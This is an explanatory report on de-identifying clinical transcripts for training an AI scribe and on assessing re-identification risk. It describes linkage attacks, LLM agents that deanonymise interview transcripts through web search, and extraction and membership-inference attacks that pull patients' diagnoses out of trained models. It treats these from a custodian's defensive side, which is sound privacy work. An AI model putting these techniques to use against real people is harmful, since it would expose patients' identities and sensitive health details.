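Once a tool has found an identifier, it can replace it in three ways. The doctor's first line to Mrs Tasker might become:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Blank | "Morning, Mrs ____. Is ____ still the best number?" |
| Typed label | "Morning, Mrs [NAME]. Is [PHONE] still the best number?" |
| Realistic surrogate | "Morning, Mrs Lowell. Is 555-0187 still the best number?" |

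Replacing identifiers with blanks loses the most information. Typed labels show what kind of information was removed. Yang and Ha report that the Korean counselling corpus uses labels such as "@NAME" and "@HOSPITAL". Surrogates keep the text natural, which also helps a model learn from it.

Surrogates can also hide the names a tool misses, an effect researchers call "hiding in plain sight". Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 mentions of names and the tool finds 928 of them, the same rate as in the Texas test. If the tool replaces those 928 with labels, anyone reading the file knows that the 72 names still visible are real. Surrogates instead mix the 72 real names with 928 invented ones, so a name picked at random has about a 7% chance of being real, and the reader has no obvious way to tell.

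The protection surrogate names give depends on replacing each person's name consistently. *AegisVox* (Singh, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a simulated consultation in which the system changed a patient's name to Nina but missed the next mention, leaving "Nina. So Doris". Anyone who read that would guess that Doris was the real name. Surrogates also don't prevent someone who already knows the patient from recognising them, or hide identifying details such as the bus crash. And they make checking harder, because a reviewer needs the original transcript to spot a missed name.

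To disguise dates, Posada and colleagues shifted all of a patient's dates by the same number of days, between 3 and 90, and calculated the number from the patient's identifier with a secret key. With a shift of 41 days backwards, a visit on 12 March and a blood test on 26 March become 30 January and 13 February. Both dates are false, but the gap is still two weeks, so a model can learn how soon doctors repeat a test.

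Conversations can reveal how far a patient's dates were shifted. If a transcript gives a shifted date for a bus crash, anyone who looks up the real date can work out the shift and undo it for every other date in that patient's file. A statement such as "I turned 47 last week" contains no date to shift. The software should remove the dates of public events and holidays rather than shift them, and the expert who assesses the data should approve the method.

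### Clinical facts lost along the way

Removing text that doesn't identify anyone can damage a record's medical content. In *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025) had a physician and a computer scientist review 500 wrong removals by each of several tools and judge whether each one changed something clinically relevant, such as a medicine, a diagnosis or a test result. Of the Llama 3.3 removals they reviewed, 18% of those in Canadian referral letters and 50% of those in American discharge summaries made such a change. Physicians rated about three quarters of these changes as high-impact.

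These are percentages of wrong removals, not of summaries. Llama wrongly removed about 25 words or word fragments per summary, out of roughly 1,500. If half of those mattered, each summary would have lost about a dozen that did. The problem isn't limited to language models. In the same summaries, 89% of the wrong removals by Deidentify, an older open-source tool, were clinically relevant.

Language models add a risk of their own, because a model that rewrites the whole note to remove identifiers, as in the Texas test, can change other words too. Burkin's tool avoids this by having the model return only a list of identifiers. Ordinary software then replaces those words in the note and ignores anything on the list that the note doesn't contain. This design is better for transcripts that will train a scribe, because a lost "not" could teach the scribe to write the opposite of what the patient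 said.

### Treating the audio

Removing identifiers from a recording involves both the words and the voice. The usual way to remove spoken identifiers starts from a transcript with a time stamp on each word. Software marks the names and places in the transcript, then covers the matching moments in the audio with a beep or silence. *EgoEMS* (2025), a dataset of emergency medical care, used this procedure. If the speech recogniser transcribes a name incorrectly, the name may stay audible.

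Voice alteration changes how a speaker sounds while keeping the words. Singh and colleagues at Oracle Health combined it with spoken surrogates. Their system gives each speaker one new voice for the whole conversation. A language model then picks surrogates for the identifiers, and speech software regenerates each affected turn with the surrogates included. They tested two versions of the last step on 390 simulated or non-patient conversations totaling 63.6 hours.

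| | Text-to-speech version | Speech-editing version |
|---|---|---|
| Planned substitutes actually spoken | 535 of 601 | 453 of 601 |
| Original identifier still present | 28 | 21 |
| Unclear whether the original remained | 40 | 92 |

Some clinical content was lost as well. When the researchers transcribed the original audio again, the new transcripts kept 97% of 25,778 clinical facts, compared with 78% when only the voices had been altered. Part of the loss may be because speech recognition works less well on altered voices, so a human listener might have understood more. But a vendor that wants the audio to train speech recognition would have the same problem.

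Replacing the voice in a recording makes it harder to match to other recordings of the same person, but how much harder depends on who is trying. Singh and colleagues tested their system against standard voice-matching software, but not against software trained on altered speech, which a determined attacker could build. Some edited passages were also easier to link to the speaker than the rest of the conversation, a difference not visible in the overall scores. Replacing the voice doesn't remove identifying details from what the speaker says.

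Altering recordings more heavily can also remove what a medical researcher wants to study. *Task-adaptive anonymisation enables privacy-preserving sharing of clinical speech data* (2026) found that recordings used to detect voice disorders were particularly sensitive to these changes. For example, generating new speech from a transcript resets the rhythm and removes the abnormal qualities of the voice. Developers mostly judge these methods with software, but *Perceptual implications of automatic anonymization in pathological speech* (2025) used human listeners, including a specialist who rated how severe each speaker's disorder sounded.

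The hospital group has good reason to keep its recordings to itself, as the makers of the Korean corpus had to.

### Adding noise to the words

None of these methods comes with a mathematical guarantee. Differential privacy does. It applies to procedures that include some randomness, and limits how much any one person's data can affect the result. A procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one patient's record, and any set S of possible results:

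Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Pr stands for probability, and e is about 2.718. The custodian chooses ε (epsilon), and a smaller value gives stronger protection. At ε = 0.1, including Mrs Tasker's record can make any result at most about 11% more likely. At ε = 1, it can make a result up to about 2.7 times as likely, and at ε = 10, up to about 22,000 times, which is too weak a limit to guarantee much protection. Developers can apply the idea while training a model, but some researchers apply it directly to text.

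Miranda and colleagues tried two such methods on the 102 Dutch notes. One turns each word into numbers that represent its meaning, adds random noise, and substitutes the word closest to the result. The other picks a substitute at random from a list of similar words. Word-level methods like these give a weaker guarantee than the formula above because they protect single words rather than a patient's whole record.

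The method that picks from lists, used alone at high values of ε, left about three quarters of the identifiers at least partly readable. This leakage stayed below 10% only when a language model had cleaned the notes before the noise was added, and those notes were of little use for training. A model that learned to tell drugs from disorders had an F1 of 0.97 with notes that had only been cleaned, but never more than 0.45 once noise was added. Even that score required an ε of 512, and the researchers acknowledge that the theoretical guarantee weakens above an ε of 10.

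They still recommend that custodians who want explicit control over the risk clean the data first and then add noise. That may suit some research, but an AI scribe has to learn to record the right drug at the right dose, and replacing words at random would defeat the purpose of training it on real visits.

### Auditing a sample

Burkin advises every site to measure recall on its own notes. To build an answer key, the group could have two people review each document independently and a senior colleague settle their disagreements, as Posada and colleagues did. At least one reviewer should know the local clinics, buildings and abbreviations. Running a language model over the same originals would help find identifiers that the reviewers missed. The group should report recall separately for names, places and dates, and for patients from different language backgrounds, with extra transcripts from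 smaller groups so that their figures are reliable.

A corpus can still contain leaked patient names even if reviewers find none in a sample. By a standard rule of thumb, if they find none in n randomly chosen transcripts, the true share with a leak is probably below 3/n. After 300 transcripts with no leaks, that share could still be 1%, or 1,000 transcripts in the full corpus of 100,000. At the pace of the Dutch annotators, checking 300 would take about 140 hours. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would require checking 3,000 transcripts and finding no leaks, which would take nearly 1,400 hours. That is expensive but not unreasonable for a project of this size.

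If the reviewers find leaked names, the group should correct the tool, run it again on everything and draw a new sample, because the corrected tool will look better on the transcripts whose mistakes it was adjusted to fix. The reviewers should also set aside any transcript, like Mrs Tasker's, from which they could still work out who the patient was.

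## Estimating the risk of re-identification

After auditing a sample, the hospital group knows roughly how many names its software missed. It still doesn't know how likely someone is to identify a patient, which depends on what that person already knows and what the transcript contains. Whether the transcripts meet HIPAA's Expert Determination standard or the European test of anonymity depends on this likelihood.

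### Linking a record to a name

Most re-identification works by linkage. The attacker finds details that appear in both the de-identified record and a source that includes names, then looks for people who match on all of them. Those people form the candidate group. If the group contains only one person, the attacker has a name, but if it contains 300, the attacker has to guess.

A patient can be unique in a corpus without being unique in the population. Mrs Tasker may be the only 47-year-old school principal in the hospital group's transcripts, while a dozen women in the state fit that description. A stranger who starts from her transcript has to guess which of the dozen she is. A neighbour who knows that she goes to that hospital can find her by searching the transcripts for a 47-year-old principal.

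In a targeted search, a neighbour or ex-husband needs to identify only one patient and can draw on years of knowing them. An attacker who tries to name everyone in the corpus has to rely on information available in bulk, and will fail with most patients. An assessor should estimate the two risks separately, because the average success rate across a corpus can be tiny even if someone who knows a patient could find that patient's transcript.

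The best-known examples of linkage come from the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney. In *Matching Known Patients to Health Records in Washington State Data* (2013), she recalls identifying the medical records of William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts, in the 1990s by matching his birth date, sex and postcode to a list of voters. She estimated from census figures that this combination was unique for up to 87% of Americans. Safe Harbor now bars custodians from sharing a full birth date or full postcode.

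For the Washington study, Sweeney paid $50 for a state file of 648,384 hospital stays in 2011 that contained no names. She then collected newspaper stories that named people who had gone to hospital, mostly after road accidents, and searched the file for stays that matched each person's age, sex, postcode, hospital, month and injuries. Of 81 people, 35 matched exactly one record, 21 matched several and 25 matched none. A reporter reached eight of the 35, and all eight confirmed that the record was theirs. Ten of the 35 records included possibly sensitive details, such as drug dependency or a sexually transmitted disease.

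HIPAA did not apply to the file, which included full postcodes, the month of discharge and ages in months. Safe Harbor permits none of these, so the result doesn't measure the risk in properly de-identified data. But the method needs little skill. Sweeney gave five of the harder cases to a temporary worker with no training in computing or medicine, who solved them all in two days.

### The risk formula

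Jiang and colleagues calculate the risk for one patient as follows:

risk = (chance that the true patient is in the predicted group) × 1 / (size of the group)

Suppose a model predicts a patient's sex, district and insurance from a transcript. There is a 60% chance that all the predictions are right, and 300 patients match them:

0.6 × 1/300 = 0.002, or 0.2%

Now suppose the attacker learns that the patient has twins, and only five of the 300 do:

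0.6 × 1/5 = 0.12, or 12%

One outside fact has raised the risk sixtyfold without any change to the transcript, so an assessor who looks only at the text would miss the increase.

Jiang and colleagues applied the formula to their 222,949 New York notes, which came from 170,283 patients. Their model predicted six attributes: the patient's sex, borough and type of insurance, whether the patient's area was richer or poorer than the median, and the year and month of the note. The model got sex right more than 99.7% of the time but did only a little better than chance on the month. The attacker could also accept more than one value for an attribute, such as the two most likely boroughs, which makes the group more likely to include the patient but also makes it larger. The researchers tried every combination of such choices and reported the highest risk, 0.34%. Guessing the most common value of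 each attribute gave a risk of 0.0091%.

They found that a diagnosis alone helps to predict the borough, because illness varies between neighbourhoods. Removing names more thoroughly therefore could not bring the risk to zero, since a custodian cannot delete the diagnoses from data meant to train a medical model.

The 0.34% figure could be too high because few outsiders would have the complete patient list used in the calculation. It could also be too low, since Jiang and colleagues calculated it for an attacker who picks at random from the candidate group. A real attacker could look up each candidate on social media, which is why they consider their estimate conservative.

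#### Why 0.34% does not scale up to the whole country

Jiang and colleagues also apply the 0.34% risk to the 278 million Americans who live in urban areas, and write that accepting it would expose more than 800,000 people. That figure doesn't follow from their formula, because candidate groups grow with the population.

They tested the attack on about 17,000 patients, so a risk of 0.34% means about 58 correct picks. (A blind pick from 17,000 people would be right 0.006% of the time. That is close to the 0.0091% baseline, which suggests that the candidates came from a pool of roughly this size.) A pool of 278 million is about 16,350 times larger. If the mix of people stays the same, a group of 100 candidates becomes a group of 1.6 million, and the risk to each person falls by the same factor:

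17,000 × 0.34% ≈ 58

278,000,000 × 0.34% / 16,350 ≈ 58

The expected number of correct picks doesn't change. To expose 800,000 people, an attacker would need thousands of separate patient lists, each covering about 17,000 people, and would have to know which list each note belonged to. This is possible, since hospitals keep such lists and criminals sometimes steal them, but it differs from the attack in the experiment.

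The hospital group could easily make the same mistake by taking 0.34% of its 100,000 transcripts and expecting 340 patients to be exposed. It should instead count how many of its own patients share each combination of attributes.

### An attacker with detailed patient profiles

Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024), in *DIRI*, report a much higher success rate at another New York hospital. They trained a model to match de-identified notes to profiles of heart failure patients, which could include the birth date, address and medical record number, and tested it on notes from other patients. Even after the most effective of three cleaning tools had masked over 20% of the text, the model matched 9% of the notes to the right person in a database of several thousand.

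The experiment favoured the attacker in several ways. The database was small, the profiles were detailed, and the researchers chose notes that contained many identifiers. They also trained the model on tens of thousands of notes cleaned by the same tool, so it could learn what that tool tended to miss. But missed identifiers don't explain all of the successes, because about half of the correct matches on heavily masked notes depended on quasi-identifiers. The model identified one patient from age, sex and city alone, because nobody else in the database matched all three.

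Neither 9% nor 0.34% is a general rate for clinical text. The method is more useful as an audit, one of the uses Morris and colleagues propose. The hospital group already has the patient list that an outsider would lack, so it can run the attack on its own transcripts, see which ones the model matches most easily, and remove more detail from those.

### Agents that search the web

The attacks described so far need a database of patients, but an AI agent (a language model that can run searches, read the results and decide what to look up next) can use the public web instead. Much of the evidence comes from 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work. The AI company Anthropic published these interviews in December 2025 after removing some identifying details.

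Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined the 125 interviews with scientists. The scientists discussed published work in 24 of them, and agents linked seven of the 24 to specific publications. Li checked each match by hand and rejected one, leaving six. Some of the publications were theses, which have only one author and so identify the interviewee. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Anthropic replied that the participants had consented to public release of the transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

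In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used an LLM agent to try to identify the scientists in 33 of the interviews. The agent named 11 of them. The researchers judged nine of the names to be right but could not confirm them, so they ran a larger test with known answers, using 338 people on the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. After the researchers removed names and links from a summary of each person's posts, the agent correctly identified 226 people (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times. These people had never tried to hide, so they were easier to find than most anonymous users.

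*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) covered all 1,250 interviews. A first pass produced 124 confident answers, but 60 of these pointed to the published dataset and three to a business. After repeated runs, 43 matches remained, or 3.4% of the interviews. A match generally counted as verified if the same person came up in at least three of four runs. Repeating the runs removes lucky guesses, but an agent can make the same mistake three times, and nobody outside Anthropic can check the names.

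Wen and Li then tested models on 822 invented interviews, each based on public information about a known, real person who had introduced themselves on Reddit. The best models identified the person in about 48% of the interviews. Three models whose weights are public identified 15% to 28% without searching the web, using only what they had learned in training. Anyone can run such models privately, so a custodian can't rely on an AI company to notice and block an attack. Wen and Li warn against treating their figures as estimates for the general population, because everyone in the test had a public profile.

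### Are patients as easy to find as scientists?

The hospital group should not apply the 25% or 3.4% rate to its own transcripts. None of these researchers sent agents to look for real patients on the web, so the rate for consultations is unknown. Scientists describe work that they have published under their own names. The interviewer also began by asking about their jobs, and Wen and Li found that the agents' searches often drew on that first answer. A doctor begins by asking what is wrong, and if the answer is a sprained ankle, there is no web page about it for an agent to find.

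The interviews show how someone could re-identify a patient who mentions something public. Mrs Tasker's school probably names its principal on its website, and newspapers covered the crash. Other patients might mention a court case, a fundraising page or a relative's obituary. Therapy clients would probably mention such things more often than people with sprained ankles, because they talk more about work and family.

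The risk of re-identification also depends on occupation. In the *AgentDoxx* test, the models confidently and correctly named 51% of professors on average, but only 6% of actors. Wen and Li attribute this gap to professors having distinctive, well-indexed work, while actors share their credits with large casts. An assessor should therefore look closely at transcripts from patients whose jobs put their names and activities online.

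Wrong answers can also cause harm. When an agent retrieved a page naming the right person but gave a different answer, it named another specific person 82% of the time. An attacker who matched Mrs Tasker's transcript to the wrong principal could spread a story about that woman's drinking, even if she had never been a patient at the hospital.

### The case that the risk is low

Ford, Pillinger and colleagues (2025), in *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, argue that hospitals worry too much about re-identification. They cite a review that found only six publicised attacks on health data, none of which involved clinical text. Only one of the six targeted data that met an existing de-identification standard, and it identified 0.013% of the people. Ford and colleagues know of no patient who has been re-identified or harmed through shared UK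 health data. They also point out that withholding clinical text means losing useful information, especially in mental health, where much of it exists only as text.

This is good evidence that attacks are rare, or at least that attackers seldom publicise them, but weaker evidence that attacks would fail. Sweeney notes that most people don't know that files like Washington's exist, so a patient who lost a job because of one would be unlikely to trace the cause. Ford and colleagues' review, published in February 2025, also predates all of the agent studies.

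They propose a formula of their own, for text in which invented surrogates replace the real identifiers:

risk = (chance that the tool misses an identifier) × (chance that the attacker recognises it as real) × (chance that the attacker gets access)

The last of these is close to zero in a secure data environment, where the custodian vets researchers and stops them from bringing in other data. That is a strong argument for such environments, but it doesn't apply to a vendor that wants its own copy of the transcripts, because the vendor's staff would already have access.

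The formula also leaves out quasi-identifiers, although Ford and colleagues discuss them elsewhere in the paper. If a tool removed every listed identifier from Mrs Tasker's transcript, the formula would give a risk of zero, even though a reader who remembered the bus crash could still identify her.

Ford and colleagues base the chance of a miss on recall, which they put at 97% to 99% for the best tools. But recall is measured per identifier, and a transcript can contain many. If a tool with 98% recall processes a transcript with 20 identifiers, and its misses are independent, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

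#### How well surrogates hide real names

Surrogates reduce the second probability in the formula. In 2020, Carrell and colleagues had people read clinical notes and try to tell the real identifiers that the software had missed from the surrogates around them. According to *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers*, the readers failed to detect about 70% of those real identifiers. *Use of "Hidden in Plain Sight" de-identification methodology in electronic healthcare data* (Farrow, Wilde and colleagues, 2022) also reports minimal risk with this method, for Scottish records in a secure environment.

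Ford and colleagues cite two reader studies and put the chance that a reader will recognise a missed identifier close to zero. Carrell's result suggests that about 30% is a safer assumption. At that rate, if each transcript has 20 identifiers and de-identification catches 98% of them, roughly one transcript in nine would contain a real identifier that a determined reader could spot. Many of these would be dates or doctors' names, which rarely identify a patient by themselves.

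Surrogates offer less protection against someone who isn't looking for names. Carrell's readers were looking for real identifiers among false ones, but an agent can ignore every name and search for the crash. The Markov chain paper also points out that when each person keeps the same surrogate throughout, a single missed mention can reveal the real name, as with "Doris" in the AegisVox example.

### Rewriting the details that identify people

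Tools that mask names and places leave ordinary phrases alone, and agents search for those phrases. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-identification*, present a tool called AURA that rewrites them:

1. An agent with web search lists the details that could identify the speaker.
2. A language model marks the passages that reveal those details.
3. The model writes several possible replacements for each marked passage and leaves the rest of the transcript alone.
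4. Other checks score each version for remaining clues and lost content, and the software keeps the best one.

The researchers tested AURA on 53 of the Anthropic interviews for which agents had already found the interviewee or a small group of candidates. They then used three models to try to re-identify the interviewees from the rewritten versions. To measure what each method preserved, they checked how many combinations of facts about a person's background and views could still be recovered.

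| Method | Interviews re-identified, out of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking names and places with Presidio, a common tool | 26 to 40 | 96% |
| One rewrite by a language model, with a short instruction | 11 to 18 | 87% |
| An earlier tool that rewrites repeatedly | 10 to 12 | 66% |
| AURA, with details chosen for each interview | 0 to 7 | 72% to 76% |
| Random word replacement, at the strongest setting tested | 0 | 0% |

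AURA clearly beat masking, but it lost about a quarter of the information and has no mathematical guarantee. A stronger model could identify people whom these three models missed. The study did not rewrite any medical consultations, where the medical content itself may identify the patient. Changing "principal at Pell Harbor High" to "works in a school" would do little harm to a scribe's training data. But a tool that looks for identifying details might also replace a rare diagnosis with a common one, so clinicians would need to check the rewritten text.

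Wen and Li tested other defences on 143 of their invented interviews. Without any defence, the models identified the person 75% of the time on average. Masking names and places reduced the average only to 62%, and at least one model still identified the person in 85% of the interviews. Replacing identifying details with plausible false ones reduced the average to 34%, but some models detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors. Instructing the models not to identify anyone reduced the average to 22%, but a hospital cannot add instructions to an attacker's model.

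### Reaching a judgement of "very small" risk

HHS sets no numerical limit on re-identification risk, so the expert has to choose one and defend it. Writing the limit down before testing helps, because a team that has already seen the results will be tempted to call them acceptable.

The expert also needs a limit for single transcripts, because the average risk can be low even when some patients are at high risk. Suppose 99,000 transcripts each carry a risk of 0.01%, and 1,000 transcripts like Mrs Tasker's each carry a risk of 50%. The average risk is only about 0.5%, but if someone attacked the whole corpus, we would expect them to identify about 510 patients, 500 of them from the 1,000 risky transcripts. Removing those transcripts, which make up 1% of the data, would cut the expected number to about ten.

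The assessment could proceed in this order:

1. **List the possible attackers.** Include the vendor's staff, anyone who might steal the data, and people who know a patient.
2. **Record what each could know.** Check what is actually available, such as voter lists, local news and the vendor's other data.
3. **Count candidate groups.** Have software extract each patient's age, job, district and unusual events, then count how many people in the relevant population share them. If the vendor wants to link several visits by the same patient, count the details from all of them together.
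4. **Attack a sample.** Use people as well as software, and include someone who knows the area.
5. **Rewrite or remove the risky transcripts,** then test a new sample.
6. **Set a date for review,** since both search tools and public information will change.

The answers can differ greatly between attackers, even for the same transcript:

| Attacker | Sprained ankle | Mrs Tasker |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger with web search | Very unlikely to find the patient | Likely to, through the crash |
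| Neighbour | Could succeed if they know about the injury | Almost certain to |
| Vendor employee with the original recordings | Almost certain to, by searching for a distinctive sentence | Almost certain to |

In an experiment on court judgments, access to the originals made re-identification much easier. Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*, had a model guess the personal details that annotators had masked in 127 cases. It recovered at most 15.3% of the details using general background documents, but 57.2% when the originals were among the documents it could consult. No amount of rewriting would make the risk very small for a vendor team that can open the original recordings, so the expert should verify that the team has no access to them.

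Testing with agents creates its own risk, because their searches would send patients' details to a search company. The group should run the model in a system that its contracts cover, and keep real patients' details out of web searches unless the contracts also cover the search provider. Staff could instead search for the public events themselves, or write fictional transcripts based on people who have agreed to take part.

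Small tests can also mislead. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026) describes an attempt to identify people in web search data. In its simulations of five attacking teams, results varied more for small populations than for large ones. If a test identified nobody in 300 transcripts, the true re-identification rate could still be 1%, by the same rule of thumb that applies to missed names.

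The expert's report should let another expert repeat the work. It should include the software versions, the sample, the failed attacks as well as the successful ones, and the reasons for each assumption. The conclusion can be short. For the hospital group, it might read:

"This finding covers the vendor's model team, which cannot open the original recordings. We assumed that its staff could search the web and news archives but had no patient list. Before testing, we set limits on the re-identification risk of 0.1% on average and 5% for any single patient. We removed 1,140 transcripts that described public events or that matched fewer than 20 people. Three reviewers and two AI models then tried to identify the patients in 3,000 of the remaining transcripts and identified nobody. We consider the risk very small for this team until December 2027. The finding lapses earlier if the team gains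 access to other patient data or passes the transcripts to anyone else."

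## Testing whether a trained model reveals patient information

The expert's finding covers the transcripts, not the model that the vendor trains on them. The vendor's model team works under a contract with the hospital group, but the finished scribe may reach thousands of users at other hospitals who have no agreement with the group. If the model has memorised what a patient said, one of those users could extract it, on purpose or by accident. The group therefore needs the vendor to test the model separately.

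### How a model memorises a patient's words

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in its training text. After each prediction, the training software adjusts the model's weights to make the correct token a little more likely. General patterns are usually enough to improve the predictions. For example, many patients who mention a sore throat also mention a cough. But no general pattern predicts that Mrs Tasker's brother lost his job at a ferry company, so the model can get better at predicting that sentence only by storing something about it.

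Repetition makes this more likely. Doctors often copy text from a patient's last note into the next one, so a single sentence about an abortion can appear in a dozen notes. Transcripts don't contain copied text, but patients who return several times may retell the same story. A vendor that trains on both notes and transcripts will pick up both kinds of repetition. Each full pass through the training data, called an epoch, repeats everything.

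Small datasets carry more privacy risk than large ones. *Towards Privacy-aware Mental Health AI Models* (2025) points out that unusual cases make up a larger share of a small mental health dataset. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) warns of a similar risk for models trained on small groups of hospital patients.

Developers usually watch for overfitting, which happens when a model keeps improving on its training text but gets worse on text it hasn't seen, but memorisation can begin earlier. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, fine-tuned a model on 10,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health to suggest diagnoses. The share of outputs that repeated 30 consecutive tokens from the records had risen substantially by the third or fourth epoch, while the model's accuracy kept improving until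 the seventh. A vendor that releases its most accurate version may therefore release one that has memorised a good deal of its training text.

### Three kinds of test

In a verbatim extraction test, the tester gives the model the opening of a training document, or some facts about a patient, and checks whether the output repeats long runs of words from the training data. Software can do this comparison quickly, but it counts harmless standard phrases as matches and misses anything the model has reworded.

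In membership inference, the tester already has a text and tries to determine whether the model was trained on it. Models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they were trained on, so the tester checks whether the model's probability for this text is unusually high.

The last kind of test checks whether a model reveals a diagnosis in different words from those in the patient's notes. If a model writes that a named patient "continues antiretroviral therapy", it has revealed that the patient probably has HIV, even if no note contains that phrase. Someone has to judge what the output means and whether the model memorised the diagnosis or inferred it. For example, a model that predicts that a 75-year-old has high blood pressure may have inferred this from the patient's age.

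### A model trained on identifiable notes

In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) combined tests of verbatim extraction and diagnosis disclosure. They further trained Qwen3.5-9B, a general language model with 9 billion parameters, on 378,035 notes from 26,948 patients at 192 American family practices. The notes still contained names and dates. Every patient had at least one of six sensitive diagnoses: depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder, bipolar disorder, abortion or HIV.

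The experiment then went as follows:

1. The researchers wrote prompts that reflected what different attackers might know, from a patient's age and occupation to part of their latest note. They removed clues to the diagnosis, such as HIV drugs in a medication list.
2. The model continued each prompt as if writing a clinical note.
3. Software searched the result for runs of 30 tokens that also appeared in that patient's real notes.
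4. Another language model judged whether the result revealed the diagnosis. It often mistook a symptom for a diagnosis, so a person reviewed every positive verdict that rested on symptoms alone and overturned 82% of them.
5. For each diagnosis, the researchers compared 200 patients from the training data with 200 others of similar age, sex and number of notes. About half of each group had the diagnosis. If the model did equally well on both groups, it was inferring diagnoses from the prompt rather than remembering them.

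| What the attacker knows | Who might know it | Average AUROC | Advantage over patients outside the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, marital status, occupation, number of children | An acquaintance | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| The same, plus name | An acquaintance | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| The same, plus some medications | A carer or pharmacist | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Name, birth date, last visit date, doctor and practice | Billing staff, or anyone who sees an appointment reminder | 0.74 | 0.22 |

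AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the diagnosis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1. Public details gave results close to chance. With the appointment details, AUROC reached 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV, and 95.9% of outputs contained verbatim text from the patient's notes, drawn from an average of 2.81 different notes.

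Those two figures are easy to misread, because Ronaghi and colleagues calculated them only from outputs that mentioned the diagnosis. For HIV, that was 62 outputs out of 200. The published figures imply that about 49 of these 62 patients had HIV, that the model said so for 31 of them, and that it never wrongly attributed HIV to the other 13. If we pair each patient who had HIV with each who did not, the model ranks 63% of the pairs correctly and ties on the remaining 37%:

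0.63 + 0.37 / 2 ≈ 0.82

By the same reasoning, the model revealed HIV for roughly a third of the test patients who had it, and an abortion for more than half of those who had had one. This leak is serious, but an AUROC of 0.82 does not mean an attacker would learn 82% of patients' diagnoses.

An attacker would also have to decide whether to believe the model. The model made no false claims about the roughly 110 patients without HIV in the test, but this doesn't rule out a false-claim rate of 1 in 100. At that rate, because only 0.9% of patients in the full training data had HIV, the model would wrongly attribute HIV to about three patients for each one it correctly exposed. False claims could also harm patients, as can happen when a web-searching agent names the wrong person.

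Counting verbatim matches also overstates the leak, because 36% of the tokens that matched a patient's notes came from templates, such as "negative for chest pain, shortness of breath", and nearly half of the matching passages also appeared in other patients' notes. But among the passages that were both revealing and specific to one patient, 37.5% appeared in more than one of that patient's notes, which fits the concern about copying text from one note to the next.

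The model had also trained for longer than it needed to. Its predictions for patients outside the training data were best after the first epoch and worsened over the next two, but the researchers tested the version from the third. A model trained for only one epoch would probably leak less.

#### Would de-identified notes leak as much?

Typing in a patient's appointment details would probably not reveal their record if the model was trained on de-identified notes. In the training data Ronaghi and colleagues used, each note began with the patient's name, birth date, visit date, doctor and practice, so typing these details led the model to continue with that patient's record. If a custodian removes the details before training, the model has nothing to match them to. The researchers acknowledge that their results may overstate the risk for de-identified data, which they did not test.

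Some patients would still be exposed. De-identification tools miss some names, and someone could also use a distinctive life event, such as a bus crash, to draw out a patient's information. The prompts with public details are only partly reassuring, because they used common attributes such as occupation and number of children and did not include distinctive events.

### Why an older model revealed so little

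A vendor may prefer to cite *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2021), which recovered very little patient information. The researchers gave invented names to the patients in MIMIC-III, a public collection of de-identified hospital records, and trained BERT on the notes. They then had the model fill in the blank in sentences such as "Mr. John Doe is a patient with ____". Its AUROC on diagnosis codes was 0.61, compared with 0.93 for ranking the diagnoses by how common they were. Inserting the patient's name into every sentence of the notes barely improved the results.

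The two studies are compatible. BERT fills gaps in text, while the newer model is much larger and writes whole notes, and Lehman and colleagues expected larger, text-generating models to leak more. BERT also had less to learn from, because only 0.3% of sentences in the notes it was trained on mentioned the patient's surname.

Even BERT showed some signs of memorisation under a stronger attack. The researchers generated text from the version with inserted names and picked out the 100 names it seemed most likely to have memorised. Of these, 84 belonged to patients in the data, though the model seldom linked the names to the right condition. The study is therefore good evidence that simple questions failed to extract patient information from BERT, but weak evidence about a modern scribe.

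### Tests on de-identified records and dialogues

Removing names doesn't stop a model from repeating the text around them. Li and colleagues tested Me-LLaMA, a medical model trained on de-identified MIMIC-III notes. Given the first 50 tokens of a passage, it reproduced a run of 30 tokens from the training data in 15.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for Llama 2, an earlier general model. Some of this was probably standard wording, but the model could also repeat a passage about a patient's family.

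Membership inference has worked less well. Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, tested Llemr, which answers questions about patients' records and also learned from de-identified data. They compared 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from its training data with 10,000 others. The AUROC was 0.54. At a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of the other pairs, the attack correctly flagged only 1.46% of the training pairs. If half of an attacker's candidates really were in the training data, a flag would be right about 59% of the time:

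1.46 / (1.46 + 1) ≈ 0.59

Rewording the questions made almost no difference, so an attacker could get this weak result without the exact training text. Stronger attacks may do better. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* cites research suggesting that a standard form of membership inference substantially underestimates leakage.

Models trained on structured records, which contain codes for diagnoses and treatments rather than sentences, have also leaked little. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, found that when given a patient's age, one such model predicted sensitive diagnoses only slightly better than chance. Its predictions improved when it was also given the first 50 codes from the record, but many of those predictions could be sound medical inference rather than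 memorization. For example, the model predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of a type of immune cell, as a doctor might.

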